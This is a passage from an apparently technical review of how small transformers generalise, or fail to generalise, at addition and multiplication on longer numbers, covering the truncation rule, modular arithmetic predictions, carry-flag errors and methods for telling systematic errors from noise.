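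Ten identical answers, like ten matches out of ten for a rule, leave considerable uncertainty. The model may still give a different answer on up to 26% of runs. With 30 identical answers, that upper limit falls to about 10%.

### What changes between runs

Variance depends on what the tester lets vary, and sampling temperature is the easiest thing to change. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model starts its answer to 1,349 + 2,705 with a 3 on 60% of runs and a 4 on 40%, then always finishes with 054. A temperature of 0.5 squares these probabilities before rescaling them, which gives 69% and 31%. Greedy decoding gives 3,054 every time. The incoherence falls from 0.40 to 0.31 to 0 although the model is the same, so greedy decoding can make a random error look systematic.

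In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), which tested decisions to refuse requests rather than arithmetic, a single run of Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the combined result of five runs 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. A similar test of repeated answers to a sum should compare the numbers, not the whole responses. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) found that nearly all of OLMoE-7B's failures under greedy decoding consisted of extra text around the answer, while all of Qwen2.5-3B's failures were wrong numbers.

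Changing the number format is more drastic, because the model receives different tokens for 1349 and 1 3 4 9. If the errors change, the model may be doing a different calculation, so it would be wrong to treat the difference as noise. Bolton and colleagues put spaces between the digits for Llama-3.2-3B, so that each digit became a separate token. The odd-even pattern was absent with and without the spaces, but they note that the model may have been too inaccurate to show it, since it got only 25% of the products right.

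The training seed sets the random choices made during training, such as the order of the examples. Researchers classically measure bias and variance by retraining a model with different seeds, but Hägele and colleagues keep one model fixed. They cite Bui, Savova and Wang (2025), who found that models with the same accuracy but different seeds could disagree on 70% of individual predictions. If one trained copy always writes 3,971 and another always writes 7,112, each has zero variance by itself, but the wrong answer depends on the seed. If every copy writes 1,054, the cause is more likely to be the training data or the network's design.

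### Separating wording from a persistent error

Rewording a question gives different runs even with greedy decoding. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) uses this to test whether models' probability judgments are consistent. Seven models gave the probability of an event, such as a factory closing. In separate calls, they also gave the probability that a news source was careful, the probability of the event if the source was careful, and the probability if it wasn't. Combining these three probabilities should reproduce the direct answer. The residual is the gap between the combined and direct answers, measured in log-odds.

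Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings and modelled the residuals as

r_ik = μ_i + e_ik

where μ_i is a fixed term for item i and e_ik is noise that changes with the wording k. The average variance among the three wordings of an item estimates the noise variance, σ². To estimate the average of μ_i², Potash squares each item's mean residual, averages the squares over the items, and subtracts σ²/3. The subtraction is needed because a mean of three noisy values still contains a third of the noise variance. The square root of the result is the persistent residual, which is set to 0 if the estimate comes out negative.

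GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, 0.26, and similar noise. But GLM's persistent residual was 0.11 (95% interval 0 to 0.25), while Gemini's was 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40). Gemini's inconsistency therefore persists when problems are reworded, while GLM's may be mostly noise. The intervals overlap, so the difference between the models is uncertain.

For a sum, the residual can be the model's answer minus the true answer. Here are three possible sets of answers to 1,349 + 2,705:

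| "1,349 + 2,705 =" | "What is 1,349 plus 2,705?" | "Add 1,349 and 2,705." | Mean error | Noise (σ) | Persistent error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,054 | 1,054 | 1,054 | −3,000 | 0 | 3,000 |
| 4,054 | 3,054 | 5,054 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 1,054 | 54 | 1,054 | −3,333 | 577 | 3,317 |

In the last row, the missing thousands digits cause most of the error, and the wording affects only the carry. A reliable estimate requires averaging over many sums. Potash put each wording to the model once, so the noise term also includes any randomness from sampling. Running each wording several times would separate that randomness from the effect of the wording.

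Potash also splits the persistent part into a lean shared by all items and a spread between items. A model that truncates is off by −3,000 on 1,349 + 2,705 and by −7,000 on 3,128 + 4,256, so its lean is −5,000 and its spread is 2,000. The thousands digits predict the spread exactly, even though it looks irregular. One can test the truncation rule by subtracting its prediction, rather than the true sum, from the model's answer. The persistent residual then drops to zero for the model that truncates, but stays large for one that always answers 3,971 and 7,606.

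### Majority voting as a test

Majority voting helps only when the right answer is the most common one. Otherwise it selects a wrong answer. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) calls this wrong consensus.

Voting over repeated answers can change a model's bias, unlike averaging them. When Hägele and colleagues averaged the probabilities from several answers by o4-mini, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers and the bias stayed the same. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, likewise suggest that extra sampling may leave a shared systematic error unchanged. A vote keeps only the most common answer, so it can reduce or increase the bias. Suppose the correct answer is 4,054. If a model writes 4,054 on 60% of runs and 3,054 on the rest, its squared bias is 0.32, and a large enough vote reduces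 that to almost 0. If it writes 4,054 on 40% of runs and 3,054 on the rest, the vote raises the squared bias from 0.72 to almost 2.

This makes voting a useful test of how a model fails, provided one looks at each problem separately. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right on each sum in one half of a test and a 40% chance on each sum in the other half, and that it always gives the same wrong answer when it misses a particular sum. A majority vote over nine runs is right 73% of the time on the first half and 27% on the second. Overall accuracy stays at 50%, just as it would if the model gave the same answer to each sum on every run.

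In *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026), majority voting slightly raised the overall accuracy of two small models on 198 hard science questions, from 34.2% to 36.9% for one and from 27.3% to 31.3% for the other. Yet it lowered accuracy on 56.6% and 65.7% of the questions, respectively. Overall accuracy still rose because a few large gains outweighed the many losses. A net gain can also hide losses when another method replaces the majority's answer, so *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) counts corrected and spoiled answers separately.

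The most common answer to each problem is also useful for testing a rule. If a model truncates on 70% of runs and writes scattered numbers on the rest, a single run matches the truncation rule about 70% of the time, while the most common answer across many runs almost always matches it. Testing the most common answers makes the rule easier to find, but the 70% rate better predicts what the model will write on its next run.

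## What rule do small transformers follow on numbers longer than those they were trained on?

Small transformers trained on three-digit numbers can learn to drop every digit beyond the third from both inputs and add or multiply what remains. Xu and colleagues posted this finding in 2023 and published it at IJCAI, an AI conference, in 2024. The truncation rule predicts nearly all of their models' outputs, and a later theory uses it to predict the results of other experiments. It is less clear how much this depends on how they laid out the numbers.

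### Models and training data

Xu and colleagues trained separate models from scratch for addition and multiplication. The addition model has three layers and represents each token as 48 numbers, which gives about 80,000 weights by the usual estimate. The multiplication model has six layers and about 2.7 million weights. The only tokens are the ten digits. Because there are no plus, times or equals signs, only the digits' positions mark where one number ends and the next begins.

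Every addition problem takes up 16 digits, five for each input and six for the answer. Zeros fill the unused slots in front of each input, and the answer runs backwards from the units, with its zeros at the end. For example, 349 + 705 = 1,054 becomes

00349 00705 450100

Writing an answer in reverse, with the last digit first, lets the model work out the carries as it writes. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023) reports that after extra training on 1,000 sums, the Davinci version of GPT-3 got 34% of new sums right when it wrote answers in the normal order and 80.9% when it wrote them in reverse.

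Xu and colleagues trained the addition model on 10,000 (1%) of the million pairs of numbers below 1,000, and the multiplication model on 50,000. The near-perfect scores described earlier come from 10,000 unseen problems of the same kind, and the zero scores come from 10,000 problems with longer numbers, of up to five digits.

### The rule on every pair below 10,000

The first clue came from a few examples. For 1,349 + 2,705 the addition model wrote 1,054, and for 3,128 × 4,256 the multiplication model wrote 32,768. The correct product is 13,312,768, about 400 times larger, but 32,768 is exactly 128 × 256. Xu and colleagues then compared the models' outputs with

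(a mod 1000) + (b mod 1000) and (a mod 1000) × (b mod 1000)

for all pairs of numbers below 10,000. There are 100 million such pairs, and 99 million of them contain at least one number longer than three digits. Xu and colleagues report that the outputs and the formulas were identical everywhere. Taken literally, this would mean that the models made no mistakes on three-digit problems either, because there the formulas give the correct answer. Since Xu and colleagues describe the accuracy on those problems as "almost" 100%, there may have been a few exceptions. But a few exceptions in 100 million wouldn't matter much, and the match can't be due to the rival rule of keeping the last three digits of the true sum, which gives a different answer on about half of the pairs.

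They state the finding in terms of equivalence classes. For a whole number p, the class of a pair (a, b) is

[(a, b)]ₚ = {(x, y) : x ≡ a (mod p) and y ≡ b (mod p)}

where x and y are whole numbers from 0 upwards, and x ≡ a (mod p) means that x and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. With p = 1000, the class of (349, 705) has 100 members below 10,000, because each of the two numbers can have any of ten thousands digits, counting 0. If f(a, b) is the model's answer, the finding is that

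f(a, b) = f([(a, b)]₁₀₀₀),

so the answer depends only on the class. Each class contains exactly one pair of numbers below 1,000, and the model has learned the correct answer for that pair. It gives the same answer to all the others. For the class of (349, 705), the addition model always writes 1,054 and the multiplication model always writes 246,045. Xu and colleagues call this equivalence generalization.

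To follow the truncation rule, a model must ignore all but the last three digits of each number and also solve three-digit problems correctly. A half-trained model may ignore the other digits but still get three-digit problems wrong, for example by giving the same wrong answer to 349 + 705 and 1,349 + 2,705. This may be why agreement with the rule on longer numbers rose towards 100% during training.

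### What happens when the set-up changes

As described earlier, changing only the thousands digits of a sum had little effect on the probabilities behind the answer. Xu and colleagues also changed the training data and the format. In two variants, the digit that was always zero in training was inside the number instead of in front of it. The table shows what the resulting rules predict for 349 + 725, whose correct answer is 1,074.

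| Always zero in training | What the model adds | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Units digit | 340 + 720 | 1,060 |
| Tens digit | 309 + 705 | 1,014 |

In both cases the model got 100% of problems right when that digit was zero and 0% when it wasn't, and all its wrong answers matched the rule. These variants show that a model can fail this way even on numbers no longer than those in its training data. The failures all involve a position that always held a zero in training, wherever it was in the number.

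Another variant, which wrote the answers in the normal order, took about 7.4 times as long to train but ended up truncating in the same way. A model that Xu and colleagues tested on numbers of up to a million and ten million did the same. They also trained models of three sizes on 20,000 and 50,000 sums, and agreement with the truncation rule approached 100% in every case.

### Why the models ignore the extra digits

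The thousands digit of every input was 0 in training, so a model could fit the examples whether it would add other thousands digits correctly, ignore them, or write nonsense when it saw them. *Explicitly Encoding Structural Symmetry is Key to Length Generalization in Arithmetic Tasks* (2024) cites earlier work that found that models generally can't generalize to longer inputs without extra information, such as a symmetry of the task built into their design.

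This explains why the models fail on longer numbers, but not why their errors are so regular. Xu and colleagues suggest that the missing digits may be the cause, but they don't show how the absence of those digits leads a model to ignore them. A likely answer involves attention, the part of a transformer that sets how much each earlier slot contributes to the next token. A slot that always holds the same digit during training provides no useful information, so attending to it wouldn't improve the model's predictions. Xu and colleagues also used weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights during training and would tend to weaken connections that serve no purpose. Their experiments don't test this explanation directly.

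The training answers also lack thousands digits above 1. The largest sum of two three-digit numbers is 999 + 999 = 1,998, so the thousands digit of an answer is always 0 or 1. To write 4,054, the model would have to put a 4 where no training answer had one. Even a model that made some use of the thousands digits in the inputs would not have been trained to write the result.

### A theory of which digits survive

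*Principled Understanding of Generalization for Generative Transformer Models in Arithmetic Reasoning Tasks* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) turned this explanation into a general theory. Three of its four authors also worked on the earlier paper, so it isn't independent confirmation. The theory covers models trained on sums in which the longer number has exactly n digits.

Every column of a sum follows the same rule. A model with an absolute positional encoding doesn't get the benefit of this, because every slot has its own code and the model has to learn the rule separately for each one. After training on n-digit numbers, it knows the rule for the first n columns, counting from the right. In the next column it has only ever written the final carry, and beyond that only zeros. According to the theory, it therefore computes

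(a mod 10ⁿ) + (b mod 10ⁿ).

This gives the right answer for shorter numbers. For longer ones the answer is always at least 10ⁿ too small.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues tested this on six-layer models with roughly ten million weights. They trained the models on numbers of four to seven digits and tested them on numbers of one to nine digits. Six of the seven training sets produced models whose answers matched the rule 100% of the time at every length. The model trained on the seventh set, which contained only sums of two four-digit numbers, still matched the rule on at least 99.5% of sums with longer numbers. *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* separately provides some support for the idea that models learn columns one at a time. Its models with an absolute encoding seemed to learn each digit of the answer independently, while those with a relative encoding learned all but the first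 and last digits together.

Multiplication fits the rule less well. A model trained on one- and two-digit numbers got nearly all of those products right, but it matched the truncated product on only 93.0% of problems with three-digit numbers and 77.7% of those with nine-digit numbers. The digits it would ignore under the rule evidently affected some of its answers, and more of them as the numbers grew. Xu, Zhao and colleagues report only how often the answers matched, so the answers that didn't match could follow a different rule or none at all. A larger model trained on three-digit products still matched the rule on 97.1% of problems with nine-digit numbers.

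The proofs are informal. They assume unlimited training and rely on a theorem that transformers can approximate any continuous function. The theorem doesn't establish which function training will produce for inputs outside the training data, and the proofs assume without justification that the model's answer won't depend on the unfamiliar digits. The experiments are therefore the main evidence for the rule.

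### Why a relative encoding should help

With a relative encoding, a model processes a column in much the same way wherever it is in the number. Xu, Zhao and colleagues argue that the model can then apply what it has learned about one column to columns further left, and so should add longer numbers correctly.

They allow for one exception. If the two digits in the next column to the right add up to 9, as 4 and 5 do in 147 + 255, whether a carry enters depends on the column after that, and so on. A model trained on n-digit numbers may fail at a column if the n − 1 columns to its right all add up to 9, because training never required it to use digits further away. Two random digits add up to 9 one time in ten, so the chance of this at a given column is 1 in 10ⁿ⁻¹, or 1 in 10,000 after five-digit training. A 20-digit sum has about 16 columns where it could happen, so the model should still get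 more than 99.8% of such sums right.

Actual models do much worse. In the main comparison in *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers*, the best model with a relative encoding, trained on numbers of up to five digits, got 98.3% of 15-digit sums right. The best score on 20-digit sums was 21.3%, though a model in a separate analysis reached 57%. Xu, Zhao and colleagues cite this paper to support their theory and didn't repeat the experiment. The results don't support the theory's predicted failure rate, but they do support its contrast with absolute encodings, which scored at most 3.1% on six-digit sums and 0% on ten-digit ones.

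*Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024) reports an even larger gap between predicted and observed failure rates. Its models trained on up to 10 digits didn't generalize to longer numbers at all, although the theory would predict a failure rate of one in a billion per column. Models trained on up to 40 digits could add numbers of up to 100 digits. Long chains of nines therefore can't be the only cause of failure, and the theory doesn't predict what the wrong answers will be.

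Under this theory, a relative encoding shouldn't help much with multiplication. The hundreds column of a product combines three pairs of digits: units with hundreds, tens with tens, and hundreds with units. With longer numbers, some columns combine more pairs than any column did in training, so they aren't shifted copies of columns the model has seen. *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* found that models with a relative encoding, trained to multiply five-digit numbers by three-digit ones, got 0% right when the first number had six digits.

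### The puzzle of modulo 100 and modulo 101

In modular addition, the answer is the remainder when a + b is divided by a fixed number p, the modulus. *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* found that when p was 100, models with an absolute encoding trained on five-digit numbers scored 99.5% on six-digit ones. With p = 101, no model generalized to longer numbers. This isn't very surprising for addition, because the models couldn't learn the task properly even on five-digit numbers. The failure is more puzzling for multiplication modulo 101, where one model got 99.1% of the five-digit problems right but only 2.5% of the ten-digit ones.

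Truncation is a simple explanation. The remainder modulo 100 is the last two digits of the sum, so a model can drop the higher digits without changing the answer, whereas the remainder modulo 101 depends on every digit.

The same idea predicts the accuracy for any modulus. Suppose the model learned on n-digit numbers. Split each longer number into the part that the model drops and the part that it keeps:

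a = A·10ⁿ + a₀ and b = B·10ⁿ + b₀.

The model answers with the remainder of a₀ + b₀ when divided by p, but the correct answer is the remainder of a + b. Since a + b is larger than a₀ + b₀ by (A + B)·10ⁿ, the model is correct exactly when p divides (A + B)·10ⁿ.

Let g = gcd(p, 10ⁿ), the largest number that divides both p and 10ⁿ. Dividing out this common factor leaves the condition that p/g must divide A + B. If A and B are random and large enough, this happens about once in every p/g problems, so

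accuracy ≈ g/p = gcd(p, 10ⁿ)/p.

If p divides 10ⁿ, then g = p and the accuracy is 100%. If A + B is always smaller than p/g, the accuracy is 0%.

For a model trained on four-digit numbers, truncation turns 11,349 + 12,705 = 24,054 into 1,349 + 2,705 = 4,054. Modulo 100, both sums give 54, so the model is right. Modulo 101, the correct answer is 16, but the truncated sum gives 14. Modulo 150, the correct answer is 54, but the truncated sum gives 4. If the second number is 22,705 instead, the dropped digits A and B add up to 3. This is a multiple of 150/gcd(150, 10,000) = 150/50 = 3, so the model should be right modulo 150. The true sum, 34,054, does leave a remainder of 4, the same as the truncated sum.

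The table compares these predictions with the results of Xu, Zhao and colleagues, who trained models with an absolute encoding on four-digit numbers. (The model for modulo 150 learned slowly, so they also gave it shorter sums.)

| Modulus | Predicted accuracy | 5 digits | 6 digits | 7 digits | 8 digits | 9 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 101 | 0% at 5 digits, then 0.99% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.9% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
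| 150 | 33.3% | 33.2% | 33.6% | 32.3% | 33.0% | 33.7% |
| 201 | 0% at 5 and 6 digits, then 0.50% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.5% |

The fit is very good, but the modulo 101 scores from six digits on don't distinguish truncation from guessing, because a model that guessed at random would also be right about 1% of the time. The score at five digits does distinguish them. At that length A and B are at most 9, so A + B can't reach 101 and a truncating model is always wrong, whereas guessing would have produced about 99 correct answers in 10,000. Accuracy modulo 201 stays at zero for one more length, as predicted. The modulo 150 result is even more convincing, because guessing would give 0.67% instead of 33%.

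Xu, Zhao and colleagues also compared the answers directly with the truncated sums. Agreement was 100% at every length modulo 101 and at least 99.7% modulo 150, but fell to 90.4% modulo 201. For multiplication modulo 101, a model trained on three-digit numbers was about 1% accurate on all longer numbers, as predicted, but its agreement with the truncated product fell from 86.6% on four-digit numbers to 54.5% on nine-digit ones. A model's accuracy can therefore match the theory even when many of its answers don't follow the rule.

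### Is the rule a product of the padding?

The main objection to these findings is that truncation may come from the zero padding and fixed positions. Xu and colleagues padded the numbers with zeros, so a longer number doesn't make the input any longer. For example, 349 and 705 appear as 00349 00705, while 1,349 and 2,705 appear as 01349 02705. The only novelty is that two positions contain a digit other than 0. The experiment therefore tests how the model handles an unfamiliar digit in a familiar position, not how it handles a longer sequence.

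Their variants don't resolve the objection, because they all keep the fixed slots. If anything, the models that ignored the units or tens digit support the objection, since they suggest that what matters is which slots never varied in training. Xu, Zhao and colleagues also padded shorter numbers with leading zeros and used an absolute encoding in their own experiments.

*Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* tested models with padding after the number instead of before it, so the first digit was always in the same slot. In one experiment, models with an absolute position encoding learned to add five-digit numbers column by column without carrying. On longer numbers, they nearly always got the five leftmost digits right and failed on the rest. For 123,456 + 111,111, such a model would typically start correctly with 23456 but might miss the final 7. The models again got the digits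 in the trained slots right, but here those were the leading digits, so "drop the digits beyond the third" is a special case of keeping only the digits in trained slots.

That layout also raises a problem for the explanation of the modulo 100 results. If the modular sums had the same padding, the last two digits of a ten-digit number were in slots that had held only padding during training. A model that ignored those slots would have scored about 1%, but the models with an absolute encoding scored 73.3%. Truncation therefore explains the results of Xu, Zhao and colleagues better than the original modulo 100 results.

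The errors are still systematic, because the rule predicts each wrong answer on problems the model hasn't seen. The objection limits which other models we should expect to follow the rule.

### Does the finding extend to large models?

Xu and colleagues chose small models partly because they couldn't tell which sums were new to a model such as GPT-4, but they suggest that larger models might also truncate long numbers. They cite earlier evidence that larger models are no better at generalizing to longer tasks, and truncation persisted in all three of the model sizes they tried. *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* likewise found that model size made little difference to performance on longer sums.

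But similar accuracy doesn't imply similar errors. A model that truncates and a model that loses carries can both fail on every long sum, and making either one larger might not help. The range of sizes is also narrow, since even the six-layer models in the later paper have only around ten million weights, compared with billions in large language models.

The differences in training matter more than the difference in size. A large model reads numbers of many lengths within ordinary text, so thousands digits appear in many slots and no slot holds only zeros. The numbers it has seen probably have no sharp length limit, either. *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* notes that integers of 15 digits or more almost never appear in print, which would make long numbers rare in the training data but not absent. A large model's training therefore mostly lacks the conditions that seem to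 cause truncation in the small models.

A tester can check whether a large model truncates long numbers without access to its training data. If the model keeps only the last k digits of each number, its wrong answers should equal (a mod 10ᵏ) + (b mod 10ᵏ). The tester doesn't know k, but 20-digit sums leave only 19 values to try. At k = 19, the tester has to account for chance matches, because a model that gets only the beginning of the answer wrong will sometimes produce the same number. A match at k = 10 would be hard to explain any other way. Xu and colleagues didn't run this test on a large model, and the two patterns that Bie and colleagues describe, close carries and misaligned numbers, are both different from truncation.

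## Does the rule change when the number layout or the training data change?

The models that truncate read their numbers from fixed slots, so a longer number only put an unfamiliar digit in a familiar place. Seine Shintani's *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* removes that condition. Shintani trained very small transformers on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, then tested them on sums written in a wider layout. A training example looks like 49+07=056, with zeros filling the unused places. The tests add one difficulty at a time:

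| Test | Example |
|---|---|
| The same sums in three-digit layout | 049+007=0056 |
| Three-digit sums with no carry into the hundreds | 241+320=0561 |
| Three-digit sums with a carry into the hundreds | 289+173=0462 |
| Three-digit sums with a carry into the thousands | 782+289=1071 |

### Why a random hold-out is an easy test

A column in long addition has 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 possible cases, one for each pair of digits with or without an incoming carry. All 200 occur in the tens column across the full set of two-digit sums. The training data therefore contain every column rule used in longer sums, and Shintani concludes that missing rules can't be the only reason for failure on three-digit sums.

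The usual test would hold out a random fifth of the 10,000 sums. Shintani tried this with a simple baseline that builds answers from the column rules found in the other 8,000 sums. It got every held-out sum right, so a perfect score on such a test gives little reason to expect correct answers to longer sums. When Shintani instead held out particular pairs of units digits or long chains of carries, the baseline got 0%. Letting it treat 3 + 7 and 7 + 3 as the same raised its score to 85% on the units pairs but left it at 0% on the chains.

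*Measuring Compositional Generalization* (2019) states that the training and test sets for such tests should contain the same basic parts in nearly the same proportions, but combine them as differently as possible. For sums, the parts would be the 200 column cases. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) notes that sampling both sets uniformly covers only a limited range of shifts.

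Shintani's argument assumes that a model can apply what it has learned in the tens column to the hundreds column. If a model with an absolute encoding learns each column separately, as Xu, Zhao and colleagues hold, it still lacks the rules for the hundreds column.

### The same sums in a wider layout

The model with an absolute encoding got 92.0% of the two-digit sums right. On the same sums in three-digit layout, it got 0.08% right, or 4 out of 5,000 over five training seeds. Guessing at random between 0 and 198 would have gotten about 25 right.

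Truncation can't explain this failure. Dropping everything beyond the second digit turns 049 + 007 back into 49 + 07, so a model that truncated would get all of these sums right. The model probably fails because the digits have moved. In 49+07=056, the plus sign is the third character and the answer ends at the ninth. In 049+007=0056, the plus sign is the fourth character and the answer runs from the ninth to the twelfth, but in training the model never wrote a digit past the ninth. This supports the objection that truncation depends on fixed slots. Shintani reports how often the answers were right but not what the wrong ones were, so the errors may follow some other rule or none.

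Shintani also tried three positional schemes designed for arithmetic, including one that links digits with the same place value. None got more than 0.02% of the sums right in the wider layout. However, when given the correct text so far, models with two of the schemes predicted the next character correctly 33.2% and 35.7% of the time, compared with 20.1% for the model with the absolute encoding. All three schemes are simplified versions of published designs, so the originals might do better.

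Only training on both layouts made a large difference, raising the score in the wider layout to 44.3%. But this training set included all 10,000 test sums in exactly the form used in the test, so the 44.3% measures how well the model learned its training examples, not whether it can transfer addition to a new layout. The model's score on the two-digit layout fell from 92.0% to 58.9%. With a single layer and 16 numbers to represent each token, the model has about 3,000 weights by the usual estimate and may be too small to learn both layouts well.

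### The hundreds digit as a carry flag

Even with both layouts in the training data, the hundreds digit of every answer is 0 or 1, because the largest sum is 99 + 99 = 198. It is 1 exactly when the tens column produces a carry. A model can therefore fit the data by using the hundreds digit only to record that carry, without learning to add hundreds digits. Such a model would write 0 instead of 5 in the hundreds place for 241 + 320, and 1 instead of 4 for 289 + 173.

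Shintani doesn't compare the carry flag with truncation, but a short calculation shows that they predict the same hundreds digit:

| Problem | True sum | Sum of the last two digits | Carry flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 241 + 320 | 561 | 41 + 20 = 061 | 0 |
| 289 + 173 | 462 | 89 + 73 = 162 | 1 |
| 782 + 289 | 1,071 | 82 + 89 = 171 | 1 |

This holds for every pair of numbers, because their two-digit endings add up to 100 or more only when the tens column produces a carry. So we can't tell from the hundreds digit alone which description is right. Truncation also predicts that the tens and units digits are correct.

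But a model that ignored the hundreds digits completely and got 44.3% of low sums right would match the truncated sum only about 44.3% of the time. A better test for such a model is whether it gives the same answer to 241 + 320 and 041 + 020.

Shintani's evidence for the carry flag comes from logits, the raw scores that a network computes for tokens before converting them to probabilities. A token whose logit is 2.3 higher than another's is ten times as likely. In a model trained on both layouts, with digits linked by place value, the flag digit's logit was higher than the correct hundreds digit's by an average of 288 on sums with no carry into the hundreds and 99 on sums with one. Leads this large make the correct digit's probability negligible compared with the flag digit's. The comparison covers only these two digits, so a third digit could have scored higher still.

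### Retraining as a test of the diagnosis

If a model follows a suspected rule, training it on examples that contradict the rule should remove the error, while training it on an equal amount of other data should not. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, used a related method on language models that failed specially built test sets. They trained the models further on a few examples from each set. If a model then did well on both the old and the new tests, its original training data had probably lacked variety. If nothing changed, the weakness was probably in the model. A model could also improve on the new test but get worse on the old one, which is harder to interpret.

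In one case, retraining on 100 examples closed over 90% of the gap between the two tests. Misspelled words, by contrast, remained about as hard as before. On a test of numerical reasoning, 100 examples closed the whole gap for one model, but its performance on the original test dropped. Liu and colleagues doubt that the model had learned to reason about numbers, because three simple rules could score over 80% on that test. One such rule is to give the usual answer whenever the phrase "more than" or "less than" appears. A model can therefore pass after retraining because it has learned a shortcut in the new examples.

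In Shintani's design, one copy of the model received extra data aimed at the hundreds digit, and a control copy received the same amount of data repeating what it already knew.

| Measure and type of sum | No extra data | Repeated data | Targeted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag's lead, no carry into hundreds | +288.0 | +335.9 | −109.9 |
| Flag's lead, carry into hundreds | +98.9 | +101.7 | −105.2 |
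| Flag's lead, carry into thousands | +238.8 | +271.5 | −30.1 |
| Answers right, no carry into hundreds | 0% | 0% | 3.3% |
| Answers right, carry into hundreds | 0% | 0.02% | 4.5% |
| Answers right, carry into thousands | 0.7% | 1.2% | 2.5% |

The lead reversed only with the targeted data, so extra training alone can't explain the reversal. But the control data contained no new kind of problem, and a model that had been writing arbitrary hundreds digits would probably also improve after training on correct ones. The reversal is therefore weak evidence that the model had used a carry flag in particular. The flag's large lead before retraining is stronger evidence. An equal number of randomly chosen three-digit sums would have been a stricter control.

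After training on the targeted data, the model still got nearly all complete answers wrong. It now got the top two digits right on 68.9% of sums with no carry into the hundreds, up from 0.02%. But when it did, it got both of the last two digits right only 4.8% of the time, compared with 1% for random guessing. Shintani infers that repairing the carry flag exposed a separate difficulty with joining the upper and lower digits.

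The retraining may have caused some of that difficulty. On sums with a carry into the thousands, the control model got the top two digits right about 100 times in 5,000, and in 42% of those cases it also got the last two right. After targeted retraining, the last two were right in 8% of the cases where the top two were. This isn't a fair comparison, because the control's 100 successes may have been unusually easy sums, but it's possible that the new data improved the upper digits and made the lower ones worse.

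### Joining the upper and lower digits

To study that difficulty, Shintani took copies of a model with a repaired carry flag and gave each copy one of four data sets of equal size. The sets contained control data, data for the upper digits, data for the lower digits, or data that taught the lower digits together with the correct upper ones. The table gives the share of answers that were entirely correct.

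| Extra data | No carry into hundreds | Carry into hundreds | Carry into thousands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 31.0% | 41.6% | 39.0% |
| Upper digits | 32.6% | 41.4% | 37.9% |
| Lower digits | 39.6% | 51.2% | 46.8% |
| Lower digits with correct upper digits | 54.1% | 70.0% | 58.5% |

This test is more informative than the earlier one because the data sets correspond to rival explanations. If the upper digits had still been the main problem, practice on them should have helped. If the model had merely been bad at lower digits, practice on those alone should have been about as good as practice on both together. The data sets ranked in the same order in a larger model with two layers and about 25,000 weights. In that model, the combined data beat the lower-digit data with all five training seeds, which would happen one time in 32 if the two were equally good.

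The percentages come from different models, so they don't show one model's progress. The control here gets 31.0% of sums with no carry right, while the model trained on targeted carry data got 3.3%. Either the starting model was already much better than the one trained on carry data, or the control data helped a great deal.

### Are the remaining tens-digit errors systematic?

Among the larger model's wrong answers after the combined training, Shintani looked at those with the correct top two digits. In 95–97% of them, only the tens digit was wrong, so the position of the error was highly predictable. If the model had replaced the last two digits with a random wrong pair, only the tens digit would have been wrong in 9 of 99 cases, or about 9%.

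Shintani also describes the direction of the error as systematic. In a separate run with ten seeds, the control model's tens digit was too low by 2.1 on average when the tens column produced no carry, and too high by 1.3 when it did. These averages must cover only wrong answers, because they are too large to cover all answers. But random errors would show much the same pattern. Without a carry, the correct tens digit tends to be high, 6.1 on average, so most wrong digits are lower. With a carry, it averages 2.8, so most wrong digits are higher. If the tens digits in the problems are evenly distributed and the model writes any wrong digit with equal probability, the average errors are −1.8 and +1.9, which have the same signs as Shintani's.

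Training on data aimed at the direction of the tens error gave 82.2% accuracy on sums with a carry into the thousands, compared with 66.4% for an equal amount of control data. Another data set aimed at the tens digit reached 76.7%. The first data set beat each alternative with nine seeds out of ten, so luck is an unlikely explanation. This is good evidence that the tens digit needed repair, but it doesn't establish that the model had followed a rule about the direction of the error.

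Comparing several seeds matters in such experiments, because a single retrained model could show a gain of ten points from the change of seed alone. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) trained a transformer to multiply four-digit numbers written with spaces between the digits. Three runs that differed only in their seed got 89%, 80% and 78% of answers right.

Shintani's staged account comes from a single-author study that used two tiny model sizes and did not systematically vary size, training settings or number format. It shows that the form of an error can change as the training data change, but it gives little reason to expect the same four stages, in the same order, in a larger model.

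### Cases that the training data rarely contain

The mix of training problems matters even when the number layout stays the same. Zhao, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Shattered Compositionality*, trained transformers with about 10 million weights on several number tasks, including sorting four numbers. A model trained on numbers drawn evenly from 0 to 9,999 reached perfect accuracy on new problems of the same kind. But when it was tested on four-digit numbers that shared their first three digits, its accuracy in ordering the last digit stalled at around 70%. On sets of numbers with different lengths, such as 15, 4, 5,303 and 920, its accuracy stayed below 10%.

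The original test revealed almost nothing of either weakness. Of the numbers from 0 to 9,999, 90% have four digits and 0.1% have one digit, so four random numbers all have different lengths about once in 57,000 problems. A test set of 10,000 would probably contain no such case. Zhao and colleagues therefore changed the training data so that close numbers and different lengths came up often.

In another mixed error, the retrained sorting model swapped or repeated pieces of numbers more often when their digits gave conflicting cues about the order. In 6,582 and 6,689, the cues agree because the smaller number has both the smaller hundreds digit and the smaller units digit. In 6,589 and 6,682, the hundreds digits still decide the order, but the smaller number has the larger units digit. The model made this kind of error in 3.61% of the agreeing problems and 6.63% of the conflicting ones. Its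 overall error rate on ordinary test problems was 1.7%.

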